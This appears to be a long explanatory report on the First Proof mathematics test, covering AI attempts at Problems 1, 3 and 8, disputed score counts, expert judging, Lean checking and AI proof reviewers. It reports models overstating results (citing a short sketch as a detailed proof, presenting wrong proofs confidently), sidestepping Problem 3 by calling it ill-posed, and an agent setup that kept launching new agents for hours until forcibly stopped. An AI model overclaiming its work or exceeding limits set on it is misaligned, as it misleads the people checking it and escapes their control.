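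The best reason to be strict about Problem 8 is that the missing detail was in joining the pieces, which is nearly all of the difficulty and is where the public models' best answers had failed. Those models could prove the vertex lemma, which Abouzaid calls an exercise in linear algebra. When a respected geometer leaves out a step, readers assume from experience that the author has checked it. They have no such grounds for trusting an AI system, especially as these systems tend to pass quickly over the hardest step whether or not they can do it.

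However, the organizers asked for the rigour that prevails in the literature, and published proofs leave out many details. Abouzaid expanded his official solution from a short motivating discussion in a research paper, adding details he would normally omit. Even so, he lists two textbooks without saying which results readers need, and he calls the extension of his construction over the faces "standard".

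His vertex lemma is false as worded because it misses a case. If two opposite edges at a vertex form a straight line, the surface there can be a simple fold, which is not a product of two corners. The gap is harmless because one can smooth such a vertex like any other point on an edge. Aletheia B dealt with this case separately. A reader who insisted on every detail would have returned both proofs for revision.

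Strictness can also lead a reader to reject good proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* found on Problem 7 that a strict checker can mistake specialists' unstated assumptions for flaws.

A workable middle position is to accept a proof if an expert could fill its gaps without a new idea. Five of the seven experts seem to have thought Aletheia B's proof met this standard, and nobody has shown that it fails. The problem is probably solved, though this is less certain than for the other five in DeepMind's total of six.

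A journal can ask the author to fill a gap in a proof. DeepMind had ruled out any reply to Aletheia, so the seven experts had to guess how a revision would go when judging whether the proof was "publishable after minor revisions". Sending the objection back would have tested whether the system could supply the missing argument, but it would also have told the system which step was weak. Under the organizers' definition, the proof might then not have counted as autonomous.

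## Problems 1 and 3: a published sketch nobody completed and a trivial answer

Problems 1 and 3 are the only two of the ten that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind claims to have solved. The answer to Problem 1 had been online for some time, with an outline of the proof. Problem 3 has a trivial answer that the question ruled out, but public models gave it anyway.

### Problem 1: a random field and its shifted copy

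A field assigns a number, such as a temperature, to every point of space. Martin Hairer's problem is about random fields in a three-dimensional box whose opposite faces are joined. The simplest random field is the free field, in which waves of different frequencies have independent amplitudes, each following a bell curve. The Φ⁴ measure adds an interaction that makes fields with a large fourth power less likely. Hairer describes it as one of very few interacting quantum field theories that mathematicians can construct rigorously.

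In three dimensions these fields are too rough to have a value at a single point, so one can only average them against a smooth function. Their squares and cubes are infinite unless one subtracts infinite constants, a procedure called renormalization.

Adding the same smooth function ψ, not identically zero, to every field gives a shifted copy of the Φ⁴ measure. Two measures are equivalent if the same events have probability zero under both. They are mutually singular if some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second, so that one could tell from a single sample, known exactly, which measure it came from.

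Both cases can occur with infinite lists of random numbers. Suppose each number is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0. Adding 0.1 to every number changes the long-run average from 0 to 0.1, so the original and shifted measures are mutually singular. Adding 1/2 to the first number, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on gives an equivalent measure, because the shift fades too quickly to be detected with certainty.

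For the free field, every smooth shift gives an equivalent measure. The same is true of the Φ⁴ measure in two dimensions, where it is equivalent to the free field. In three dimensions, the Φ⁴ measure and the free field are not equivalent. In the solutions that Abouzaid and colleagues published, Hairer explains that this equivalence is lost at dimension 8/3, in a sense that allows fractional dimensions. For shifts, the borderline is exactly 3, and his problem is to determine whether the Φ⁴ measure and its shifted copy are equivalent there. He and Jacopo Peroni proved that the two are mutually singular for every smooth shift ψ.

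### How to tell the two apart

Hairer and Peroni look for a quantity that tends to zero for the original field and to infinity for the shifted one. They compute it as follows for a field u:

1. Keep only the waves in u with frequency up to N. The result, u<sub>N</sub>, is smooth, so one can cube it.
2. Form the renormalized cube u<sub>N</sub>³ − 3c<sub>N</sub>u<sub>N</sub> + 9d<sub>N</sub>u<sub>N</sub>. Here c<sub>N</sub> is the average square of the free field cut off in the same way, and d<sub>N</sub> grows at least as fast as a multiple of log N.
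3. Average this against ψ, divide by (log N)<sup>γ</sup> for some γ between 1/2 and 1, and let N grow.

For the original field, the term 9d<sub>N</sub>u<sub>N</sub> cancels a divergence in the cube. The largest remaining part comes from the cube of the free field and typically fluctuates by about √(log N). Since γ is greater than 1/2, dividing by (log N)<sup>γ</sup> sends this part to zero as N grows.

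For the shifted field, the same formula also contains 9d<sub>N</sub>ψ<sub>N</sub>. Nothing in the cube cancels this term, because the divergence came from the roughness of u and ψ is smooth. Averaged against ψ, the term is about 9d<sub>N</sub> times the integral of ψ², which is positive. It still tends to infinity after the division, at least as fast as (log N)<sup>1 − γ</sup>, because γ is less than 1.

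The two fields separate very slowly. With γ = 3/4, and ignoring constants, log N must reach 10,000 before the random part shrinks to about 0.1 and the effect of the shift grows to about 10. N then has more than 4,000 digits.

### A tempting argument that is not a proof

There is a much shorter argument for the same answer. Physicists write the Φ⁴ measure as if each field Φ had a probability density proportional to

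exp(−∫ (½|∇Φ|² + ¼Φ⁴ − ½CΦ²) dx)

where C is an infinite constant. Dividing the formula for the shifted measure by the formula for the original leaves a term that diverges like log N. The ratio of the densities therefore seems not to exist, which suggests that the measures are mutually singular.

Hairer gives two reasons why this is not enough. The argument relies on the renormalized cube of the field being a well-behaved random object, but no such object exists in three dimensions. The correlation between its values at two points would scale as 1 over the cube of the distance between them, which grows too fast near distance zero to have a finite integral. Hairer and Peroni avoid this problem by dividing by a power of log N.

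The other flaw is that a sequence of densities can grow without bound even when the measures converge to an ordinary distribution. For example, take densities on the interval from 0 to 1 proportional to exp(−n cos(nx)). As n grows, the density's spikes get taller but also closer together, so the probability spreads out evenly and the limit is the uniform distribution.

### The sketch on Hairer's homepage

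The organizers' rule was that no answer should have appeared in any public forum, so Problem 1 arguably did not belong in the batch. Including it accidentally tested whether a model could turn an expert's outline into a proof. The models could also draw on a 2024 preprint by Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji, which the official proof relies on heavily and which contains lemmas closely related to the proof's two main technical ones.

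GPT-5.2 Pro cited the sketch as a detailed proof, though Hairer called it "very short" and far less detailed than a published article.

In other runs, a model started from the claim that the Φ⁴ measure in three dimensions is equivalent to the free field. Shifting the free field by a smooth function gives an equivalent measure, so the same would have to be true of the Φ⁴ measure. That deduction is valid, but the premise is true only in two dimensions. Barashkov and Gubinelli had already published a self-contained proof that it fails in three, in *The Φ⁴₃ measure via Girsanov's theorem* (2021). Neither version of Aletheia gave an answer.

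Daniel Litt was puzzled that no model had filled in the sketch. The organizers' tests suggest that the models may have treated it as a finished proof.

### OpenAI's attempt at Problem 1

OpenAI's posted attempt came much closer. It gives the right answer and uses nearly the same quantity as Hairer and Peroni, a renormalized cube divided by the logarithm raised to a power between 1/2 and 1. It blurs the field slightly instead of cutting off its high frequencies, and the width of the blur shrinks extremely fast, as exp(−eⁿ) at step n. The reference list does not include Hairer's note, so it doesn't show whether the model had seen the sketch.

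The weak point is the claim that, for the original field, the renormalized cube converges once one removes a part that fluctuates by about the square root of the logarithm. Nearly all the difficulty of the problem is in this step. OpenAI's text calls it "not a new estimate" and refers readers to sections of several long papers, mostly without theorem numbers. One sentence in the argument breaks off into garbled text.

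Hairer and Peroni also rely on the literature here, and they once dismiss a difference between their approximation and the one in the paper they cite. But they split the cube into separate terms and show which published result controls each one. They also give their own proofs of the two logarithmic bounds that the choice of γ depends on.

The term that should cancel the divergence also has a plus sign in Hairer and Peroni's formula and a minus sign in OpenAI's. The two agree if the constant in OpenAI's term is negative, but the text establishes only that it is not zero. If the constant were positive, the term would add to the divergence instead of cancelling it, and the estimate would be false. An expert could fix this problem quickly, but it is still worrying in a proof whose central step summarizes other people's conventions.

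OpenAI never listed this attempt among those it thought likely to be correct. It may well be close to a proof by the previous section's standard, that an expert could fill the gaps without a new idea, but as written it is more like a longer and better sketch than the published one.

### Problem 3: a random process with a prescribed outcome

A Markov chain is a process that moves at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Under mild conditions, the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value, wherever it starts. These values form its stationary distribution. One can check a proposed distribution by testing whether a single step of the chain leaves it unchanged.

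In Lauren Williams's problem, the states are the rearrangements of a list of different whole numbers that includes 0 but not 1, such as 3, 2 and 0. The target distribution comes from two families of polynomials in variables x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> and parameters q and t, with q set to 1. Each list has one symmetric interpolation Macdonald polynomial, P\*, defined by requiring it to vanish at certain points. In *A combinatorial formula for Interpolation Macdonald polynomials*, Ben Dali and Williams (2025) wrote P\* as a sum of interpolation ASEP polynomials, F\*, one for each rearrangement. The target probability of a rearrangement is its F\* divided by P\*.

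ASEP is a model of particles hopping around a ring. Earlier work had found particle models that match the ordinary Macdonald polynomials. Williams asked for one that matches the interpolation version and is "nontrivial", meaning its rules must not use the F\* polynomials.

### Why one standard method answers every such question

Without that condition, the problem would take a few lines, because the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm builds a Markov chain for any target distribution. For example, if three states A, B and C have weights 1, 2 and 3, their target probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. At each step, the chain proposes one of the other two states with equal probability. If the proposed state's weight is at least as large as the current state's, the chain moves there. If it is smaller, the chain moves with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one, and otherwise stays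 where it is.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

From C, for example, the chain proposes A half the time and accepts with probability 1/3, so it moves to A with probability 1/6. If the chain starts with the target probabilities, the chance that it is at A and moves to B is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and the chance that it is at B and moves to A is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other pairs balance too, so the distribution does not change.

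The same construction works wherever the weights come from. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with the F\* polynomials gives a chain with exactly the distribution Williams specified, at least where their values are positive. But we learn nothing about the polynomials from this chain, because we must already know them to write down its rules.

### The human chain

The official solution by Houcine Ben Dali and Williams places the numbers on a ring with positions 1 to n. Each positive number is a particle and 0 is a vacancy. One step of the chain has three parts:

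1. **The bell.** A bell rings at one position, with probabilities that depend on t and the x's.
2. **The push.** The particle there leaves and travels clockwise. Whenever it passes a smaller number, it takes that place with probability 1 − t and otherwise keeps going. A particle that it pushes out sets off in the same way. The push ends when a particle lands in the vacancy, which leaves the bell's position empty.
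3. **The return.** The vacancy moves to position 1 and travels clockwise back towards the bell. At each position k on the way, it can take the place of the particle there, which then travels on instead. Whatever is still travelling when it reaches the bell settles there.

During the return, a traveller that meets a number at least as large as itself takes its place with probability

p<sub>k</sub> = t<sup>1−n</sup>(1 − t) / (x<sub>k</sub> − t<sup>2−n</sup>)

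There is a similar formula for meeting a smaller number. The rules never use the F\* polynomials.

The smallest example has two positions and the numbers 2 and 0. The target probabilities of (2, 0) and (0, 2) are proportional to x<sub>1</sub> − 1/t and x<sub>2</sub> − 1. If t = 1/2, x<sub>1</sub> = 3 and x<sub>2</sub> = 4, these probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. The bell rings at each position half the time, and p<sub>1</sub> is 1/2.

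Starting from (2, 0), if the bell rings at position 1, the particle moves to position 2. If it rings at position 2, the vacancy there moves to position 1 and displaces the particle half the time. The total chance of moving to (0, 2) is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. From (0, 2), the particle moves only if the bell rings at position 2, and half of those times it returns to position 2, so the chance of ending at (2, 0) is 1/4. The flows balance, since 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/4 × 1/4. The moving probabilities equal the target here, but not in general for longer lists.

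The general proof uses signed multiline queues, which are diagrams of stacked rows of balls joined by strands. Adding up the weights of the diagrams gives the F\* polynomials. The diagrams alternate between two kinds of layer. Ben Dali and Williams show that one kind encodes the push and the other encodes the bell and the return, so adding a pair of layers corresponds to one step of the chain. The known recursion for the polynomials then means that a step leaves the distribution unchanged.

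Ben Dali and Williams (2026), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation for Interpolation Macdonald Polynomials*, extended the result to lists with repeated numbers.

### How the models avoided the question

The best answer in the organizers' tests was Metropolis–Hastings. Sometimes a model replaced the F\* polynomials with the signed multiline queue formula, which gives the same values. This arguably satisfies the condition as worded, since the rules are no longer stated in terms of F\*, but Williams reasonably counted it as the same trivial solution.

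Another common response was to answer the question for ordinary Macdonald polynomials instead of interpolation ones. Ayyer, Martin and Williams had already solved that problem with the t-Push TASEP, a chain that uses the push without the return. Ben Dali and Williams point out that their own chain turns into the older one when the x's are very large, because p<sub>k</sub> tends to zero and the return changes nothing. The models had therefore given a limiting case of the right answer, without the return, which was the only new part.

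DeepMind's Aletheia B also produced a proof for Problem 3, but its own final check rejected it.

OpenAI's attempt avoids the intended question in a different way, by answering no. It calls the problem "not a well posed question" because Williams did not say which values the variables may take. In the two-position example above, it sets t = 2, x<sub>1</sub> = 0 and x<sub>2</sub> = 10. The "probabilities" are then −1/17 and 18/17, and no Markov chain can have a negative one.

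The calculation is correct, and the problem statement did leave out a condition. The official solution adds the condition that t is between 0 and 1 and every x<sub>k</sub> is greater than t<sup>1−n</sup>. But a mathematician who noticed the omission would have added a suitable condition and then looked for a chain. OpenAI's text even describes what is missing, a range of values in which the target is never negative and an explicit rule within that range, but goes no further.

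On Problem 1, OpenAI's model had handled the same kind of omission well. Hairer did not say that the interaction strength must be nonzero, so the model briefly covered the zero case, where the answer is the opposite, and then turned to the nonzero case he intended.

### The solution Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed

Armstrong and colleagues wrote that they had "AI-solved" Problem 3, but their report does not include the result of their audit. A referee would have to check that the chain has the right distribution and that its rules are not just the target formula rewritten.

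Besides the repeated audits, they describe using many AI agents in parallel. The agents tested small conjectures numerically, explored alternative proofs and searched the literature. This sped up the work a great deal, but the agents were hard to control. When the team set no limit on the number of agents a model could use, it kept launching new ones for hours, and they had to force the program to stop.

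The volume of text was also a difficulty, because agents returned as many as 60 pages at a time. The team found it had to shorten the argument throughout the work, not only at the end. It asked for the essential steps of the proof, a list of what the proof depended on, and each claim in a single sentence. It also automated some of the copying between models, because otherwise the people became the bottleneck.

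The prompts they quote contain no mathematics, but people decided when a model was stuck, when to audit and what to cut, so a correct proof from this process would not clearly meet the organizers' definition of autonomy. They also do not say which problem they were working on when their model found what looked like another participant's write-up.

### Has AI solved either problem since?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed an AI proof of either problem. In March, Howlett reported that AI had at least partially solved as many as eight of the ten problems. OpenAI and DeepMind together claimed successes on eight problems, all except Problems 1 and 3, so his count seems to exclude the proof by Armstrong and colleagues.

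Ingo Althöfer's website has AI-written drafts for both problems and a comparison by ChatGPT that lists how each draft differs from the official solution. The comparison is not an expert's verdict, and referees never judged any of these attempts because the first batch had no formal grading.

A proof from a newer model would now be hard to interpret, because the model could have read the official solutions.

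## How many problems were solved and who judged them

Across all attempts, AI systems probably solved eight of the ten problems. The organizers gave no grades, so every published total is someone's unofficial count. The counts differ in whose attempts they include and in how sure the experts had to be that a solution was correct.

In the table, "claimed" means that OpenAI listed the proof as likely to be correct. The figures for Aletheia come from Feng and colleagues and show how many of the experts DeepMind consulted accepted its preferred answer.

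| Problem | Organizers' tests | OpenAI | Aletheia (best of two) | Other notable attempts | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Not claimed; right answer with a weak key step | No answer | AI drafts on Ingo Althöfer's website, which no referee judged | No confirmed AI proof |
| 2 | Wrong | Claimed, then withdrawn | Correct, 4 of 4 | A third DeepMind agent, correct according to its team | Solved |
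| 3 | Trivial answer | Not claimed; answered "no" | No answer | Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed a proof | No confirmed AI proof |
| 4 | Wrong | Claimed | No answer | Archon's Lean version of OpenAI's proof | Solved and checked in Lean |
| 5 | Right theorem, flawed proof | Claimed | Correct, 4 of 4 | None | Solved |
| 6 | No proof | Claimed, after a prompt that named the method | No answer | A solution from Cursor | Solved and checked in Lean; autonomy disputed |
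| 7 | Wrong | Not claimed | Correct, 3 of 3 | *A First Proof Sprint* gave the wrong answer | Solved |
| 8 | Wrong when joining the pieces | Not claimed | Accepted by 5 of 7 | Alfieri and Novak with ChatGPT, incomplete | Probably solved |
| 9 | Correct | Claimed | Correct, 4 of 4 | Tom de Groot's proof in Lean | Solved and checked in Lean |
| 10 | Correct | Claimed | Correct, 2 of 2 | Mokhtari and Woodruff with a public model, correct | Solved |

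### How each total follows from the table

The lowest total, two, is the number of correct answers public models gave in the organizers' tests, which allowed a single prompt and no follow-up. Howlett counted three for public models by including the other groups that worked with them that week, but he did not name the third problem.

OpenAI's total is five problems (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), down from six after it withdrew its proof of Problem 2. The Sociable reported that when Jakub Pachocki announced the six, he added that "some further ones look promising". OpenAI had not added any of those to its list by 20 February.

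DeepMind counts six problems as solved (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10). This total uses the better of Aletheia's two answers to each problem and includes Problem 8, which a majority of the experts accepted. If the experts had to be unanimous, the total would be five.

OpenAI's list of five solved problems and DeepMind's list of six share Problems 5, 9 and 10, so together they cover eight problems. The public models solved two of the three shared problems, which doesn't change the total. Only OpenAI solved Problems 4 and 6, and only DeepMind solved Problems 2, 7 and 8. Lauren Williams told Howlett she was surprised that each system had solved several problems the other could not.

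Howlett wrote that AI appeared to have solved as many as eight "at least partially", which allows for the doubts about Problem 8 and about human help. Daniel Litt put the total for all attempts at six to eight, and told Howlett it was "maybe eight". The count drops from eight to six if it excludes Problem 8, on which the experts disagreed, and Problem 6, because Litt thought OpenAI's prompt broke the organizers' standard for autonomy.

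No independent count seems to have replaced the companies' own counts. In a November survey, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) still credits OpenAI with about five solved problems and Aletheia with six.

### Who judged the proofs

Abouzaid and colleagues describe the grading of the first batch as "Informal Zulip discussion". The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics hosted the forum on Zulip, a chat program that sorts messages into topics. Each problem that Aletheia answered had its own topic, where mathematicians could comment publicly on the proofs.

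An open forum lets anyone point out an error, including people no company would have thought to ask. But nobody there has to read a whole proof or give a verdict, so a proof with no objections may be correct, or it may not have been read carefully.

DeepMind also recruited its own experts, asking at least two academic mathematicians for independent opinions on each problem and consulting more people when the first were unsure. Some of these experts were partly affiliated with Google. DeepMind collected 24 verdicts on the six preferred answers, and 22 were favourable.

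The paper does not name the judges, but it thanks several people with relevant backgrounds for their help. Jim Fowler proved the theorem that explains why simple arguments fail on Problem 7. Gilad Lerman and Daniel Miao worked with Joe Kileel on the 2024 paper that Problem 9 extends. The paper also thanks Litt, so he was not a complete outsider to DeepMind's effort when he gave his estimate.

OpenAI mentioned "feedback from experts" without giving their number, names or verdicts. For *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Yifeng Sun collected First Proof solutions with clear verdicts. He included only two of OpenAI's five proofs as valid, those of Problems 4 and 6, and wrote that mathematicians had reached a consensus on them, partly through discussions on Zulip. OpenAI's proofs of Problems 5, 9 and 10 may well be correct, but they have had less public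 checking.

### Objections to the scores

A company that picks its own judges can choose friendly ones, or stop asking once it has the answer it wants. On Problem 8, however, DeepMind kept asking after three specialists had approved the proof, and the result went from unanimous to split. It also released the raw prompts and outputs and linked to the public discussion of each problem, so a sceptic can look for errors without relying on DeepMind's experts. OpenAI published all ten proofs, but no transcripts and no record of who had approved what.

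Every total above is also open to the objection that people chose which answers counted. This includes the organizers' own total, because the organizers reported the best answers from their tests. Only DeepMind disclosed enough for readers to estimate the effect of this selection, which was one extra problem compared with Aletheia B alone. Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

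The standard for a correct proof was also unsettled. The project's website asked for the rigour that prevails in the literature, and participants discussed what that meant in a Zulip topic called "Mathematical standard". DeepMind's team cited a message there in support of its own test, "publishable after minor revisions". The team published this interpretation on 24 February, when it already knew the experts' verdicts. Its solutions to Problem 8 and probably others would have failed a stricter test, such as "publishable as written", since the team does not claim that its solutions were ready for publication.

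In the companies' defence, they had no official standard to follow. The organizers had set no grading scheme and had expressly declined to call their list a benchmark. Feng and colleagues quote the website's definition, explain how they read it and accept that other readings are reasonable, which is a good answer to the charge that DeepMind bent the rules. But without an official standard, "six out of ten" is not a benchmark score and is a poor basis for ranking systems.

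### Why checking took so long

The main difficulty was the number of wrong proofs. Litt told Howlett that the models had solved perhaps eight problems but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". On the day the solutions came out, Howlett expected experts to need days to vet the submissions. OpenAI took six days to withdraw its proof of Problem 2.

Correct proofs take longer to referee than wrong ones, because a referee must be satisfied with every step of a correct proof but can stop reading a wrong one at the first fatal error. Awkward writing makes the checking even slower. Kileel found part of a correct proof of Problem 9 "fidgety", and DeepMind's team at first guessed that Aletheia B's correct proof of Problem 7 was wrong.

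Few people can grade these solutions. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), Bryan Wang quotes a DeepMind paper on the Erdős problems. The DeepMind team found it infeasible to evaluate its model's answers to all the problems listed as open, because relatively few experts can judge a solution and even they need substantial time. The First Proof organizers recruited about 30 referees to grade 39 solutions in the second batch.

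AI systems have since made the backlog much larger. In October 2026, according to Liu, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, about half of them unverified. Within days the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

### Checking proofs in Lean

One remedy is to translate a proof into Lean and have a computer check it. Three of the ten problems (4, 6 and 9) now have an AI proof or a later proof that has passed this check. For Problems 4 and 6, the check settles whether OpenAI's arguments are correct, regardless of who chose the judges, but it does not show how much help the model had.

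Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement someone typed in. A person still has to decide whether that statement matches the original question, which is hard for some of the ten problems. On Problem 3, the trivial Metropolis–Hastings chain has the required distribution, so Lean would accept a correct proof of that. But Lauren Williams also required the chain to be "nontrivial", a condition on how the rules are described, which is difficult to express formally. Problem 5 asks for a definition, and Lean cannot check whether a proposed definition is the one Andrew Blumberg had in mind.

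One claim about the first batch is that a formal tool approved a wrong proof of Problem 2. The claim is hard to assess without seeing exactly what the tool checked, but a small change in the problem's statement could explain it. Problem 2, which Paul Nelson contributed, becomes much easier if the function W may depend on the representation π, and some public models had answered that version. If someone gave that version to Lean, Lean could correctly certify a proof that does not answer Nelson's question. Liu reports a similar dispute over a much larger result, OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an added force. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

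Lean also depends on how much mathematics people have already formalized. Its main library, Mathlib, covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a substantial part of graduate mathematics, but research proofs often need more. That limit has eased quickly. In November 2026, according to Liu, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it in Lean, reportedly in about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. Translating a First Proof lemma looks modest by comparison, and a Lean version of Aletheia B's proof of Problem 8 would settle the disagreement about its missing details.

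Mathematicians still have to understand a proof after it has been certified correct. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes an OpenAI proof that starts where one of his papers stopped. He presumes it is correct because there is supposedly a Lean formalization. He thought he might check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach.

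### Automated reviewers

The other remedy is to have AI models referee proofs written in ordinary prose, which avoids translation. Participants were already doing this during the test. *Multi-Agent Strategy for Solving Research-Level Mathematics* (Wolz, 2026) describes a workflow in which Gemini 3.0 Pro planned and assembled the proofs, Claude Opus 4.6 checked computations and ChatGPT 5.2 acted as a hostile reviewer. Aletheia's final check was also an AI reviewer of this kind, and it passed three answers that experts later rejected.

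Sun's June 2026 study is the most direct test of such reviewers on First Proof. He collected 21 proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The valid ones were nine by Aletheia and OpenAI's proofs of Problems 4 and 6. The invalid ones were eight from the organizers' tests, Aletheia A's answer to Problem 7, and OpenAI's withdrawn proof of Problem 2. He ran four checkers three times each and counted an invalid proof as caught only if the checker found a real error in it.

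| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, reading the whole proof under strict instructions | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, given one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent, which justifies every step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Telling Codex to be strict made it reject more good proofs than GPT-5.4 did, but it caught hardly any more bad ones. Splitting the proof into sentences reduced the number of good proofs rejected and increased the number of bad ones caught. Sun's agent then caught the last bad proof but also rejected one more good one.

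Two of the three valid proofs that the agent rejected were Aletheia's answers to Problem 10. Tamara Kolda's question requires only that the kernel matrix be positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on its diagonal. The proofs divide by the diagonal entries, which specialists assume are positive. The agent's objection is technically correct, but an author could answer it in half a sentence.

Sun describes the experts' verdicts on his 21 proofs as unambiguous, but two of seven experts refused to accept Aletheia B's proof of Problem 8, which he counts as valid. His agent's approval of that proof is therefore weaker evidence than its approval of the others.

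The sample also makes the checkers look more reliable than they would be in practice, because about half of Sun's proofs were valid, while most real submissions are wrong. Suppose that 10 out of 100 submissions are correct and that the error rates in the table still apply. GPT-5.4 would accept about 8 correct proofs and 21 wrong ones, so most of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. The sentence-by-sentence reader would accept about 8 correct proofs and 9 wrong ones.

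Sun's agent would accept about 7 correct proofs and none of the wrong ones, which would make it useful to a referee. But ten invalid proofs are too few to establish that it never accepts a wrong one. A checker that accepts a quarter of wrong proofs would still reject all ten about 6 percent of the time.

Newer reviewers have found errors in harder material. Liu describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them. Running on GPT-6 Astra, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. In a number theory manuscript, it found an error that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had missed over 12 rounds of review. Liu presents OSVerify as one of his own group's systems, and these are selected successes. They show it can find real errors, but a journal relying on it would also need to know how many errors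 it misses and how often it objects to a sound proof.

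## How the press and mathematicians read the results

The first reports on First Proof treated it as a setback for AI. By April, after experts had read the companies' proofs, a leading science magazine compared the same results to finishing graduate school. Mathematicians also disagreed, largely because they had expected different things. Later events in 2026 have tested some of their statements.

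### Interviews before the results

The New York Times published Siobhan Roberts's interviews with four of the organizers on 7 February, two days after the problems came out and six days before the solutions did. The organizers could therefore describe only their preliminary tests. Lauren Williams said that on her problem a model kept presenting a solution as final, then finding a flaw and starting again, until it was in an infinite loop.

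Martin Hairer compared some answers to a bad undergraduate's paper and said the models' constant confidence made checking their work "intellectually painful". But when Roberts asked whether he was unimpressed, he said no, and that he had at times been "quite impressed" by how well a model strung together known arguments with a few calculations in between.

The Star left that answer out of its reprint, where the caption to Hairer's photograph says that it takes a human to assess "just how poorly they perform". The New Savanna blog post *Three mathematicians are not impressed with the ability of AI* (2026) quotes the answer under a headline that contradicts it.

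Hairer also described an e-mail from a school student who feared that AI would make mathematicians useless. He replied that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he had not seen a plausible example of a language model coming up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". The organizers hoped their test would counter hype that scares off students and funders. That gave them some reason to welcome a low score, though Williams readily said in March that the AI systems had impressed them.

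### A verdict within hours

On 14 February Howlett opened his Scientific American report by saying that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians". At that point he had the organizers' score of two out of ten, OpenAI's claim to have solved six, with a possible gap in at least one solution, and experts' first impressions of many other submissions. He warned that it was too soon for a final count. DeepMind did not publish Aletheia's answers until four days later.

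Most of his factual claims have proved correct. No system came close to solving all ten problems, and most of the submissions were wrong. But these facts don't support the verdict, because a score on ten lemmas is weak evidence of whether AI will replace mathematicians. Even a perfect score wouldn't have settled that question, since proving lemmas is only part of the job.

The people Howlett interviewed that day had much the same evidence but reacted differently. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had recently used AI to solve an Erdős problem, thought the models had struggled and was "somewhat disappointed". Scott Armstrong, who had worked on the problems with AI himself, said that colleagues were "in shock" and that the tools were already changing mathematics. Howlett pointed out that even a few valid solutions would probably have been impossible months earlier. A score of two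 out of ten could seem poor or startling, depending on whether it was compared with AI's recent solution of an open problem or with the models of the previous summer.

### A month later

Howlett's second report, on 16 March, called the results surprising. By then experts had accepted five of OpenAI's proofs and most or all of Aletheia's six. Williams now said the problems were at the forefront of what AI models, "perhaps together with experts", could solve.

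Howlett also raised a new concern, that AI might not let more people contribute to mathematics, since the companies had solved eight problems between them and everyone else only three. He mistakenly wrote that both companies had posted answers to all ten problems. The error matters for judging DeepMind, because Aletheia gave no answer to four and its developers considered that restraint a strength.

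In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* compared AI systems' 2025 Olympiad results to entering an ambitious college programme, and First Proof to "the moment they finished graduate school". It noted that the systems had solved over half the problems "with varying levels of autonomy".

Nobody had rerun the test since February. The assessment improved because experts had now read the proofs. Still, the comparison to a doctorate is too generous. Howlett had described the lemmas as mini problems that one might give a talented graduate student, but a doctorate also requires years of work on one subject and the ability to tell when an argument is unsound. The models had produced far more wrong proofs than right ones and presented both with equal confidence.

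### The flavour of 19th-century mathematics

Mohammed Abouzaid told Howlett in February that the correct AI solutions he had seen "have the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", while he and his colleagues were trying to build the mathematics of the 21st. Howlett explained the remark in the Scientific American podcast *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026). Mathematicians often prove something by inventing a concept that makes the truth easier to see and later leads to other results. AI systems tended to combine existing tools instead, often in a roundabout way, so a reader could accept every step without seeing why the conclusion had to be true.

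Howlett also mentioned a counterexample, an AI proof from First Proof that several mathematicians had called beautiful and said they would never have thought of. He didn't identify it.

Abouzaid's remark applies to some of the proofs but not others. It applies to his own Problem 8, where he replaced surfaces with functions so that the method would extend to higher dimensions, while Aletheia B fitted the pieces together directly. OpenAI's proof of Problem 4 is also more elementary than the human one, but that makes it easier to follow. The remark doesn't apply to Aletheia B's proof of Problem 7, which depends on a theorem from 1988. DeepMind had not yet published that proof when Abouzaid spoke.

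### Proving lemmas as one part of research

In the New York Times interview, Williams divided mathematical research into three parts: coming up with a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and answering those questions and proving the answers correct. First Proof tested only the last part because it is the easiest to measure. Abouzaid added that mathematicians often judge a result by the new questions it raises, and that settling a conjecture can disappoint them if it leaves nothing further to ask.

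In her February essay, Kolda wrote that judgement would still be left to mathematicians if someone fixed the models' false citations and other errors. Much of her work is turning a client's vague problem into a precise mathematical question. A human collaborator may argue that she is asking the wrong question, but an AI has no opinion on whether the question makes sense. She had told Roberts that an AI has "whatever viewpoint I tell it to have".

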